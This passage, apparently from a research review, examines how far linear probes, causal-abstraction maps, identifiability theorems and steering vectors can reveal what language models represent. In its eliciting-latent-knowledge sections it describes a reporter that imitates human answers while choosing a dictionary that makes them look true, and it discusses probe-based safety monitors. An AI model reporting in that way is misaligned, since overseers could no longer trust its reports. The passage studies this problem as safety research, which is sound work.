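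A probe f applied to g(h) is the same function of the input as the probe f∘g applied to h. Changing the coordinates by g while keeping the family of probes is therefore equivalent to keeping the coordinates and changing the family. Usable information stays the same if the family is closed under the change, as the linear family is under affine maps. For other maps, whether the network "contains" a concept depends on the family of probes. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) draw the same conclusion about comparisons between networks. Two representations that differ for a restricted family of predictors may be equivalent for a more expressive one.

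### What quadratic probes recover

If a nonlinear map has turned a concept into a product, the obvious remedy is a probe that can multiply. Lee and Kondor's equality task is the four-point example in more dimensions, and quadratic probes solved it but linear probes did not. Lee and Kondor also tested a harder version, circular N-parity, which has 2N training points with labels that alternate around a circle. To fit these labels, a probe's score must change sign 2N times around the circle, but a polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N scored 0.985 to 0.995 on held-out points.

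Polynomial probes of any fixed degree fail under some nonlinear changes of coordinates. A smooth map can place any 2N representations, half of them positive and half negative, around a circle so that the two classes alternate. Every probe of degree less than N then misclassifies some of them.

Lee and Kondor then tested a more realistic case, subject–verb agreement. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the equality of two binary features. The researchers trained 30 linear probes for basic features of single words, applied them to a subject and a verb, and fitted a second probe to the resulting 60 scores. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of Pythia. The "single product" probe multiplies two linear functions of the scores and adds simpler terms.

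| Second probe | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Single product | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe can represent everything the single product can, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data. Probes fitted directly to the full representations scored 20 to 32 percentage points below the single product. The linear probe scored well above 0.5, unlike in the four-point example, probably because singular and plural words are not equally common. If most verbs are singular, a singular subject is more likely than a plural one to agree with whichever verb it is paired with.

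These results show that a suitable probe can combine two features, but not that the network had combined them. To stop the probes from exploiting other similarities between words in the same sentence, Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence. The network never processed the two words together, so it cannot have computed whether they agree; the probe computed this from the network's representation of each word's grammatical number.

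That may be all a safety monitor needs. Lee and Kondor also looked for cases where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Detecting these cases requires combining two features, the risk of the prompt and whether the response is a refusal. A linear combination of the two probe scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and a single product had 0.976. But the probe does that multiplication, so the result is not evidence that the network itself combines the features.

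### Why a stronger probe is not a general remedy

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a probe can apply any invertible map before reading a concept, intervening on the network doesn't reliably rule out concepts that only the probe computes. The intervention changes the decoded concept and tests whether the output changes in the right way, which would suggest that the network uses the concept.

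They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map φ, which is an invertible change of coordinates at each layer, and assigns some of the new coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. The test has the following steps.

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to both representations.
2. Take the coordinates assigned to one variable from the second input and copy them into the representation of the first.
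3. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its computation.
4. Run the algorithm on the first input, but give the variable the value it has for the second, and check whether the two outputs match.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions.

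- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same representation.
- At every layer, each possible output has some representation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ as a lookup table. Countably many inputs produce only countably many representations, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can be chosen to make every new coordinate identify the input on its own. Each coordinate then determines the value of any variable. Copying a coordinate from one input to another creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused representation. The combination still identifies both inputs, which is enough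 to work out the algorithm's answer, and the proof picks an unused representation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm's computation is therefore done when φ is chosen, and the network only looks up the result.

The construction needs unlimited precision. A coordinate stored as a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, too few to give every possible text its own value. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, and their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

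Their experiments show that learned maps can have the same problem. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models, on a task of completing sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other. The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size tested, though these models had learned nothing and so could not have been implementing the algorithm. The 410M model only begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect intervention accuracy at every stage of training. With linear maps, intervention accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

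Another experiment used a logical task that two algorithms can solve, because "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to store the intermediate steps of the first algorithm in its second layer. When they tested that layer with linear maps, the first algorithm had nearly perfect accuracy and the second about 75 percent. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy for both, so the results did not show which algorithm the network was using. The same thing happened when they trained a network on the second algorithm.

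The maps also worked on sentences outside the training set, so ordinary overfitting does not explain these results. But the training and test sentences shared names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410M model on sentences with entirely new names, the nonlinear map failed on the randomly initialised version and still worked perfectly on the trained one. This result covers only one task and one model size, but it suggests that a demanding test of generalisation can distinguish structure in the network from structure in the map. Such a test is difficult to apply to eliciting latent knowledge, because the most important cases to generalise to are ones that people cannot check.

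Sutter and colleagues conclude that restricting φ to linear maps may miss concepts that the network stores nonlinearly, but that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The linear restriction has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though there were examples in smaller networks.

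*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features to imitate a variable from the hypothesised algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too restrictive for some tasks, but more flexible linear maps made such false links more likely. Ordinary probing has a related weakness. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites theoretical results predicting that, in the limit of very wide networks, linear probes can read the same things from random features as from trained ones.

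### What survives every smooth change of coordinates

Another response to the ambiguity is to rely only on structure that no smooth invertible change of coordinates can alter. Let J be the Jacobian, at some point, of the function that takes one layer's representation to the next. If we change the coordinates of both layers, with Jacobians A and B at the corresponding points, J becomes BJA⁻¹. By choosing A and B, we can turn J into any matrix of the same shape and rank. Near a typical point, then, the rank is the only property of the function that every change of coordinates preserves. The rank can still be informative. For example, if a layer with 512 coordinates passes on only a 22-dimensional summary, the rank is at most 22 in every coordinate system.

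At larger scales, a smooth invertible map also preserves the topology of the representation space, including whether a set is in one piece and whether it has holes. Suppose a concept applies only inside a circle in a two-dimensional representation. No smooth invertible map of the plane can turn the circle into a straight line, because a circle is a closed loop and a line is not. A linear probe therefore can't read this concept correctly at every point of the plane after any such map. It can if the network adds a third coordinate equal to the squared distance from the circle's centre. It can also do so after a suitable map if we only consider a finite set of inputs, since a smooth invertible map can rearrange those points arbitrarily.

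Rank and topology are too coarse to determine what a representation means. Two concepts that each divide the space into two simple halves, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond", may be indistinguishable by these measures. Allowing every smooth change of coordinates also makes other useful properties uninformative. For example, researchers often look for coordinates in which only a few variables affect each other, but such coordinates then always exist, so finding them reveals nothing about the network. Learning more requires using the network's architecture, data or training to rule out some changes of coordinates.

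### Truth under a convenient dictionary

The same freedom creates a problem even for honest reporters. Suppose we require a reporter's answers to be true of the predictor's internal state, according to some dictionary that links words to internal variables. Logicians call such a dictionary an interpretation, and a set of sentences is true in the model-theoretic sense if it is true under the given interpretation. This kind of truth is easy to achieve, because by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. If human answers are the only constraint, a reporter could predict what a person would say and then construct a dictionary that makes the answer true of the predictor. The dictionary would be chosen to fit, like the lookup table in the causal abstraction proof. The reporter would give the same answers as the human simulator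 without ever misreporting the predictor by its own dictionary.

Simplicity depends on the coordinates, which complicates the reasonable reply that training also favours simple dictionaries and that accidental matches break down as the labelled examples become more varied. In the four-point example, let b be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it is not. Let a be 1 if the camera works normally and −1 if a thief has tampered with it so that it shows the opposite of the truth. The product ab then represents what the camera shows.

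Suppose people can label only the cases without tampering, where a = 1. There b equals ab, so the labelled points are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in both coordinate systems, with the same labels. A logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights therefore returns the same probe in both, and that probe reads the second coordinate. This coordinate is the truth about the diamond in (a, b), but in (a, ab) it is the camera image, which is wrong in every case of tampering. The same procedure finds the direct translator in one copy of the network and the human simulator in the other, although both copies have identical outputs and both probes fit the labels perfectly.

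## Which changes of coordinates trained language models leave open

A network can store (a, ab) instead of (a, b) without changing its outputs only if its later layers undo the change. After a language model's final layer, the only remaining steps are to take dot products of the representation with the tokens' output vectors and apply a softmax to get next-token probabilities. Different output vectors can compensate for an invertible matrix applied to the final representation, but not for nonlinear changes such as multiplying two coordinates or cubing one. Equal outputs therefore restrict the final representation far more than the earlier ones.

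### Equal outputs and the final layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under a condition on the output vectors, two networks with the same output probabilities have final representations that differ only by an invertible matrix. The theorem covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, the older language model BERT and ordinary image classifiers. Write h(x) for the final representation of a text x and γ(y) for the output vector of a token y. The model's probabilities are

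p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·γ(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. Suppose a second network, with h′ and γ′, gives the same probability to every token after every text. The proof has three steps.

1. Divide the probabilities of two tokens y₁ and y₂ and take the logarithm. Z(x) cancels, which leaves h(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)). The probabilities are the same in both networks, so h′(x)·(γ′(y₁) − γ′(y₂)) has the same value.
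2. Repeat this for n pairs of tokens, where n is the number of coordinates. Make the first network's differences the columns of a matrix L and the second's the columns of L′. Then L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x).
3. If L and L′ are invertible, h′(x) = Ah(x) with A = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ. This matrix is the same for every text.

For example, suppose a text gives log ratios of 3 and 1 for two pairs of tokens. If the first network's differences for these pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its representation h must be (3, 1). If the second network's are (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), its representation h′ must satisfy 0.5h′₁ − 0.5h′₂ = 3 and h′₂ = 1, so it is (7, 1). For any text, the same calculation gives h′₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and h′₂ = h₂.

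The *diversity condition* requires L and L′ to be invertible. This means that the differences between output vectors span the whole space, which takes at least n + 1 tokens. A ten-class image classifier with 512 coordinates cannot meet the condition, because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences. Language models can meet it easily. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many times its number of coordinates.

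The theorem is consistent with the impossibility results for unlabelled data, because the next token acts as a label for the text before it. Under the diversity condition, the final representations of two networks with the same width and the same outputs can differ by any invertible linear map, but in no other way. So if a linear probe can read a concept from one network's final layer, some linear probe can read it from the other's.

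The architecture may further narrow the possible changes of coordinates. Many language models apply RMSNorm just before the output layer, which gives every representation the same length before the learned gains rescale its coordinates. If two such models have identical outputs, and their representations point in enough different directions, the matrix that maps one model's representations to the other's must preserve this length once we divide out the gains, so it is a rotation or reflection.

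### Models of different width

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that have the same outputs but different numbers of coordinates, and to output vectors that don't span the whole space. Its simplest example has two coordinates and three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens' scores are h₁, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ adds the same amount to all three, the softmax cancels it, and only h₂ affects the probabilities. A second model can therefore add a cosine wave to h₁ and keep the same outputs, although no matrix maps one representation to the other.

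In general, the representations span one space and the differences between output vectors span another. Marconato and colleagues project the second space onto the first to get the part of the representation that affects the probabilities, and they call the dimension of this part the model's *effective complexity*. Two models of any width have the same outputs exactly when their effective parts have the same dimension and matching linear maps connect the effective parts of their representations and output vectors. Outside the effective part, the representations of two such models can differ in any way.

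If a model with 5,120 coordinates has exactly the same outputs as one with 4,096, both have an effective complexity of at most 4,096. At least 1,024 dimensions of the wider model then have no effect on its next-token probabilities, or its representations do not use them. The wider model must therefore fail the diversity condition, even if its vocabulary is large.

### When a linear property holds in all equivalent models or none

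Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear properties equivalent models must share. They considered a context s, such as a sentence, followed by a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?", and a reply, here "yes" or "no". A model has the property they call relational linear probing if a linear probe on h(s), the representation before the query appears, reproduces the model's relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the query.

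Their theorem concerns a slightly stronger property, *relational linearity*, which requires the part of the post-query representation that determines the reply to be an affine function of h(s). If one model has this property, every equivalent model has it too, provided that the directions that distinguish the replies lie in the effective part of the output vectors and the directions of h(s) that the affine function depends on lie in the effective part of the representation.

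The second condition matters because it makes the probe convertible. Let P and P′ project the two models' representations onto their effective parts, and let B be the matrix that connects these parts, so that Ph = BP′h′. If the probe's weights w lie in the effective part, then

w·h = w·Ph = w·BP′h′ = (P′Bᵀw)·h′,

which is a linear probe on the second model. If w has any component outside the effective part, the first step fails. The probe then depends partly on something that another model with the same outputs may store differently or not at all.

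If a linear property meets the theorem's conditions, either all equivalent models have it or none do. Because "none" is possible, the theorem does not show that language models have linear properties.

It also guarantees less than researchers commonly observe. For example, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the effective part, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log ratio of one pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the other pair's after every text. Equivalent models must therefore agree on which differences are parallel within the effective part, but outside it the differences can have any direction.

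Yet parallel differences often appear in plots of the leading principal components. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside the effective part would dominate such plots. They infer that the distortions are small in these models, either because the diversity condition holds or because training favours some equivalent models over others. If the second explanation is right, linear structure is more reliable in practice than the theorem guarantees.

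### Knowledge that the outputs never express

Suppose the model in the three-token example stores b, the truth about the diamond, in its first coordinate and a, the state of the camera, in its second. Only the second coordinate affects the outputs, so a model with the same outputs could store b³, ab or zero in the first. A linear probe can still read b from b³, since b is either 1 or −1. It cannot read b from (ab, a), and if the first coordinate stores zero, no probe can read b. Matching outputs therefore do not guarantee that a probe can read knowledge that doesn't affect those outputs.

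If a language model meets the diversity condition, its final layer has no such hidden coordinates. But then its final layer has nothing to reveal that the outputs do not already contain. Any probe weights w are a combination of differences between output vectors,

w = α₁(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) + … + αₙ(γ(yₙ) − γ(y₀)),

so the probe's score is

w·h(x) = α₁ log(p(y₁ | x)/p(y₀ | x)) + … + αₙ log(p(yₙ | x)/p(y₀ | x)).

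Someone who knew the exact next-token probabilities could compute this score, or that of any other probe whose weights lie in the effective part, without looking inside the network. The theorems therefore rule out coordinate ambiguity for exactly those final-layer probes that need no access to the network's internals, but the purpose of eliciting latent knowledge is to learn what the outputs don't reveal.

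Some knowledge may still affect the probabilities too faintly for anyone to notice. For instance, a fact about the diamond might change the log ratios of a few unlikely tokens by 0.001. A probe could amplify that signal, and two models with exactly equal outputs would both contain it. But two models whose log ratios differ by 0.01 could differ completely in that signal, so the guarantee for such a probe holds only if the models' outputs match unrealistically closely.

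One reply is that a suitable question could make the hidden knowledge affect the outputs. The theorems assume that two models agree after every text, including one that ends with "Is the diamond in the vault?" A model that never mentions the diamond unprompted may still answer this question. Since a user can ask about almost anything, agreement on all possible questions fixes far more than agreement on ordinary text.

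This helps if the model answers honestly. At the end of the question, the difference between the output vectors of "yes" and "no" is itself a linear probe, and it works in every equivalent model. But it reads only the answer the model is about to give, even if the model has learned to give the answer a person would believe. Equal outputs do not guarantee that anything else the model may have computed can be read out linearly.

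A probe applied before the question can also fail because the passage's final representation, h(s), need not contain the answer, even if the model answers correctly a few words later. When a transformer answers a question about an earlier passage, its attention heads retrieve information from the passage's intermediate representations. The model uses h(s) only to predict the token right after the passage. The middle layers are a more promising place to look for unexpressed knowledge, but these theorems do not cover them.

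### Agreement with another model and agreement with the truth

Two learned representations can differ only by a matrix without either matching the real factors behind the data. For example, both could encode what the camera shows and omit what happened to the diamond. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction and proves a result about the true latent variables. The proof requires assumptions about how the data arise. It first covers a method that trains a network to tell individual training examples apart, then extends to ordinary classification.

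- Each class has a central direction v_c, and there are enough of these directions, sufficiently spread out.
- The latent vector z of an example is a point on a sphere, scattered around its class's direction with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is roughly a round Gaussian cloud on the surface of the sphere.
- The process that turns z into an observation never gives two latent vectors the same observation.
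- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

The network's representation then equals the true latent vector up to a linear map. A simplified argument shows why. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class c given z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This has the same form as the model in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, with z as the representation and κv_c as the output vectors. A perfectly trained network reproduces these probabilities, so we can treat the true latent variables as a second network with the same outputs. By the earlier proof, a matrix then relates the network's representation to z.

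The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the shape of the clusters. If they were elongated instead of round, the log ratios between classes would contain products of the latent variables, which a linear function of z could not reproduce. The theorem also assumes that the class directions are sufficiently spread out, which rules out latent variables that have no effect on the labels, so it does not cover unexpressed knowledge either. Reizinger and colleagues report that classifiers recovered latent factors up to a linear map in simulated data and on a standard disentanglement benchmark. They could also linearly decode stand-ins for such factors from models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These experiments suggest that the conclusion holds somewhat beyond the assumptions, but they do not test facts that have no effect on the labels.

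Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover less in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They define a concept as a linear function of the latent variables, so all latent vectors with the same value of the concept form a flat subspace. An unknown nonlinear process turns the latent variables into observations, and the researcher has several datasets, each favouring particular values of some concepts. If the datasets differ enough, they determine the chosen concepts up to simple ambiguities such as shift and scale, even if the remaining latent variables stay unknown. Applying this to truthfulness would require datasets selected by what is true, including cases where people are fooled. The theorem assumes that concepts are linear in the latent variables, so it does not explain why they should be.

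### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, because their limited capacity means they only approximate the distribution of real text. Marconato and colleagues add that a model with a softmax output cannot match the true distribution exactly, because it gives a positive probability to every possible text, including texts that never occur. Models from different developers also usually have different vocabularies, a case the theorems do not cover.

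Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while their representations are far from linearly equivalent. The KL divergence is the average difference between the two models' log probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first model.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the output vectors lie around a circle, and each class's representations cluster near its output vector. The second model has the classes in a different order around the circle, with each cluster moved together with its output vector. Every input is still closest to the correct output vector, but the classes have different neighbours. As all the output vectors grow longer and the representations stay fixed, the correct class's probability approaches 1 in both models, the neighbours' probabilities approach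 zero, and so the divergence between the models approaches zero.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. The table also gives the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map connects two representations and close to 0 if they have almost no linear relationship.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
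| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Lee and Kondor proved that networks with nearly equal output scores have nearly linearly related final representations. Their result is compatible with this one because the two measure closeness differently. Lee and Kondor use the distance between the raw scores, which counts every token equally, while the KL divergence gives almost no weight to a token with a probability of one in a million.

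Suppose one model gives the labels "cat", "dog" and "spaceship" the scores 20, 10 and 0 for a picture, and another gives them 20, 0 and 10. Both give "cat" a probability above 99.99 percent, and the KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.00045. But the distance between their scores is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Doubling all the scores lowers the divergence to about 0.00000004 and raises the distance to about 28. By Lee and Kondor's measure, the models are far apart and doubling the scores moves them further apart, so their theorem guarantees almost nothing about them.

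The KL divergence is the more relevant measure for training, because the usual training loss also weights tokens by how often they occur. Training therefore does little to fix the relative scores of implausible tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues note that text often has only a few plausible next tokens. Other texts make different tokens plausible, which fixes more of the scores, but only for those texts. So the final representation of a real language model is less tightly constrained than the exact theorem suggests.

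This kind of rearrangement can affect probes. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one model and between the car and horse clusters in another. If the clusters sit around a circle, a linear probe (here, a straight line) can separate trucks and ships from everything else in the first model but not in the second, where the two clusters are not neighbours.

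This example is weaker evidence than the theorem. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs were quite different. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large given that guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. With nine dimensions and output vectors in general position, a linear probe could separate any group of tight clusters from the rest. Language models fall between these two cases, since they have thousands of dimensions but tens of thousands of tokens.

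Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that, when small enough, does guarantee similar representations. It compares the models' log probabilities for each label, adjusted for how much they vary across inputs, and depends on the label with the worst match, however improbable. If this distance is at most ε, representations with n coordinates differ by at most 2nε on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

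Trained networks have more similar representations than these bounds guarantee. When Nielsen and colleagues widened the layers of small classifiers from 16 to 256 units in synthetic tests, separately trained networks became more alike in both their outputs and their representations. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training. Both findings suggest that large models may be close to linearly equivalent at the final layer. Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee this, so it would be a result of how training works.

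### Middle layers

Probes and steering vectors usually target middle layers, where the theorems do not apply. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of intermediate representations an open problem, and Lee and Kondor write that the symmetries of middle layers need not be affine.

A small construction shows that equal outputs cannot guarantee a linear readout there. Let two coordinates of the residual stream hold a and b, each either 1 or −1. Add a block that reads the current values (a, c) and adds ac − c to the second coordinate. Ordinary neurons can compute this. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and for these values

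ac = ReLU(a + c) + ReLU(−a − c) − 1.

The first time the block runs, c is b, and the second coordinate becomes b + (ab − b) = ab. If an identical block follows, c is ab, and the second coordinate becomes ab + (a·ab − ab) = b. Leaving aside the normalisation steps, the two blocks cancel out, so the network's outputs stay the same. But between the blocks, no linear probe can read b from these two coordinates.

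There is no obvious reason why training would waste two blocks in this way, and the construction shows only that the outputs do not rule it out. This freedom is wider than that of relabelling a single network, because the networks with and without the two blocks compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Whether the architecture forces linear structure

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. Attention heads and the output layer both read the residual stream through matrices. If every part of the network does so, they reason, any feature that one part passes to another must lie in the same subspace in every context. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would then share a direction.

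Their main theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It applies only to "communicable" features, defined as those that a single linear readout can recover in every context. If that readout has weights w, two texts with the same value of the feature have the same score w·h, so their representations h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The relevant information therefore lies along w in every context. This argument is correct, but it does not show that the features a network uses must have such a readout.

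A feature that a transformer uses need not be linearly readable from the residual stream, because the transformer's blocks also contain nonlinear steps. For example, a block can use the ReLU formula for ac to compute whether a and c are equal, although no linear probe could read this from (a, c). The block reads the residual stream linearly, but the feature becomes linearly readable only after the block has computed it.

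The architecture provides a weaker reason to expect linear structure. A block adds each neuron's activation to the residual stream along a fixed direction. If a single neuron tracks a concept, a linear probe can then read that concept from the residual stream, as long as the other neurons' contributions do not interfere too much. This argument does not apply to a concept that depends on a nonlinear combination of several neurons.

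Saurez and colleagues also argue from limited capacity. A language model has many more tokens than coordinates, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. They argue that if tokens share attributes and each text involves only a few of them, the best solution is to build the output vectors from a smaller set of shared directions. This is a more substantial reason for linear structure because it does not define the features as linearly readable, but it concerns the output vectors and so the final layer.

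Their evidence from inside the network is suggestive. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared each attention head's output for a class name, such as "France", with its average output for indirect descriptions of the same class and of other classes. Across four sets of classes, including countries, animals and emotions, the outputs were more similar for the matching class in 86 to 98 percent of the heads. Directions for concepts therefore carry over between contexts in many parts of the model, but this does not show that they had to. The comparison also uses cosine similarity, which can change when the coordinates do.

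In the most informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. They also fitted a linear probe to the same final representations, which did not influence the transformer's training. In one run, the nonlinear network was about 95 percent accurate on held-out problems and the linear probe only about 20 percent. In other runs, the transformer's representations of the numbers happened to form a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded too.

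The experiment shows that training alone does not always produce linearly readable answers, which counts against explanations that rely only on gradient descent. It also supports a link between a linear output layer and linear structure at the final layer, although this link is almost true by definition, since an accurate output matrix is itself a set of linear probes for the answer. The experiment also suggests that a linear output layer does not ensure linear structure at middle layers. Everything after a middle layer acts as a nonlinear head, so an ordinary transformer has the same freedom there as the modified one had at its final layer.

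## Why a steering vector is not unique even in fixed coordinates

Different steering vectors can have the same effect even in fixed coordinates. In the three-token model, the first coordinate of the representation does not affect the probabilities, so adding (5, 1) changes them in the same way as adding (0, 1). A change of coordinates also turns one steering vector into another, but it changes the rest of the network to match, whereas here both vectors work in the same network.

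### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that large language models generally have this ambiguity. Let o(h) be the list of logits, the raw scores of all possible next tokens, that the later layers compute from a middle-layer representation h. The Jacobian J of o has a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of h. If we add a steering vector v with strength α, then to first order

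o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ change the logits in the same way. If h has n coordinates and J has rank r, the null space has n − r dimensions. For example, if J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third coordinate has no effect, and (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) are equivalent steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone cannot show which direction represents a trait such as formality, however many outputs a researcher collects.

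The algebra is correct. Whether it describes real steering vectors depends on what J looks like in a trained model.

### Null spaces that differ between inputs

Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt and every strength. But J depends on the prompt, so to leave the outputs unchanged, v₀ must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Suppose there are three coordinates, and the outputs depend on coordinates 1 and 2 for one prompt and on coordinates 2 and 3 for another. Each Jacobian has a one-dimensional null space, but only the zero vector lies in both.

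In many language models, the last normalisation step is RMSNorm, which removes differences in length, so lengthening h just before this step does not change the output. The direction of h is therefore always in the null space at that point, but this direction differs from text to text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume, without measuring it, that the null spaces overlap because all prompts probe the same output subspace. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models, using texts that ranged from news to recipes and Python code. Each Jacobian described how a small change at a middle layer affects the last layer one token later. The average Jacobian looked quite different from the individual ones, both in its leading directions and in how strongly it amplified them.

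Ostrow and colleagues also construct a set of matrices that each respond strongly to only a few directions, although their average responds equally to all of them. So the matrices for individual prompts can each respond weakly to most directions without sharing a null space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the averaging method, finds for each token the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. The paper notes that these directions may span the whole residual stream. If they do, every steering vector has some average effect on the logits.

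### Weak effects and large steps

The argument also needs J to have an exact null space, but Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence of a low *effective* rank, which roughly counts the directions that have a large effect. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for the individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Layers 5 to 19 shrank some directions but eliminated none, and the most amplified direction typically grew 100 to 1,000 times as much as the least amplified one.

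When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers together, the effective rank fell to 6.7 out of 4,096. Their measure, the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, can be low even when no direction is lost, so it doesn't support their description of about seven directions surviving. For example, a matrix that amplifies one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 20. They also ran each layer on a single token without its context and kept only the 512 largest singular values while multiplying. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline through the layers with a different kind of Jacobian, so the concentration in a few directions is probably real.

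Low effective rank supports the weaker claim that many additions to v change the outputs only slightly, provided the additions are not too large. If J shrinks a direction to a thousandth of its length, adding one unit along it moves the logits by 0.001, but adding 1,000 units moves them by 1. The vectors nearly equivalent to v therefore lie within a bounded range along that direction instead of extending indefinitely.

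Large additions can also matter when the first-order effect is exactly zero. Suppose h = (3, 0) just before the last normalisation step, and the output matrix reads only the first coordinate. Ignoring constant factors, RMSNorm divides h by its length, so the normalised first coordinate is 1. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate of h lowers this value only to 0.999, but adding 4 raises the length to 5 and lowers the value to 0.6. Every logit then shrinks by 40 percent, which makes the model's predictions less confident.

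Trained models appear to use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost entirely to directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed such directions from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Some removals clearly changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, but the change was much smaller when they held the normalisation scale fixed.

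Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation. They call the nonlinear error negligible because two steering vectors gave similar trait scores at strengths up to 3. That test compares two steered outputs with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one matches the linear formula.

### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used the mean difference between their middle-layer representations as the steering vector v. They steered the models on 100 other prompts, once with v and once with v + u, where u was a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs for the trait.

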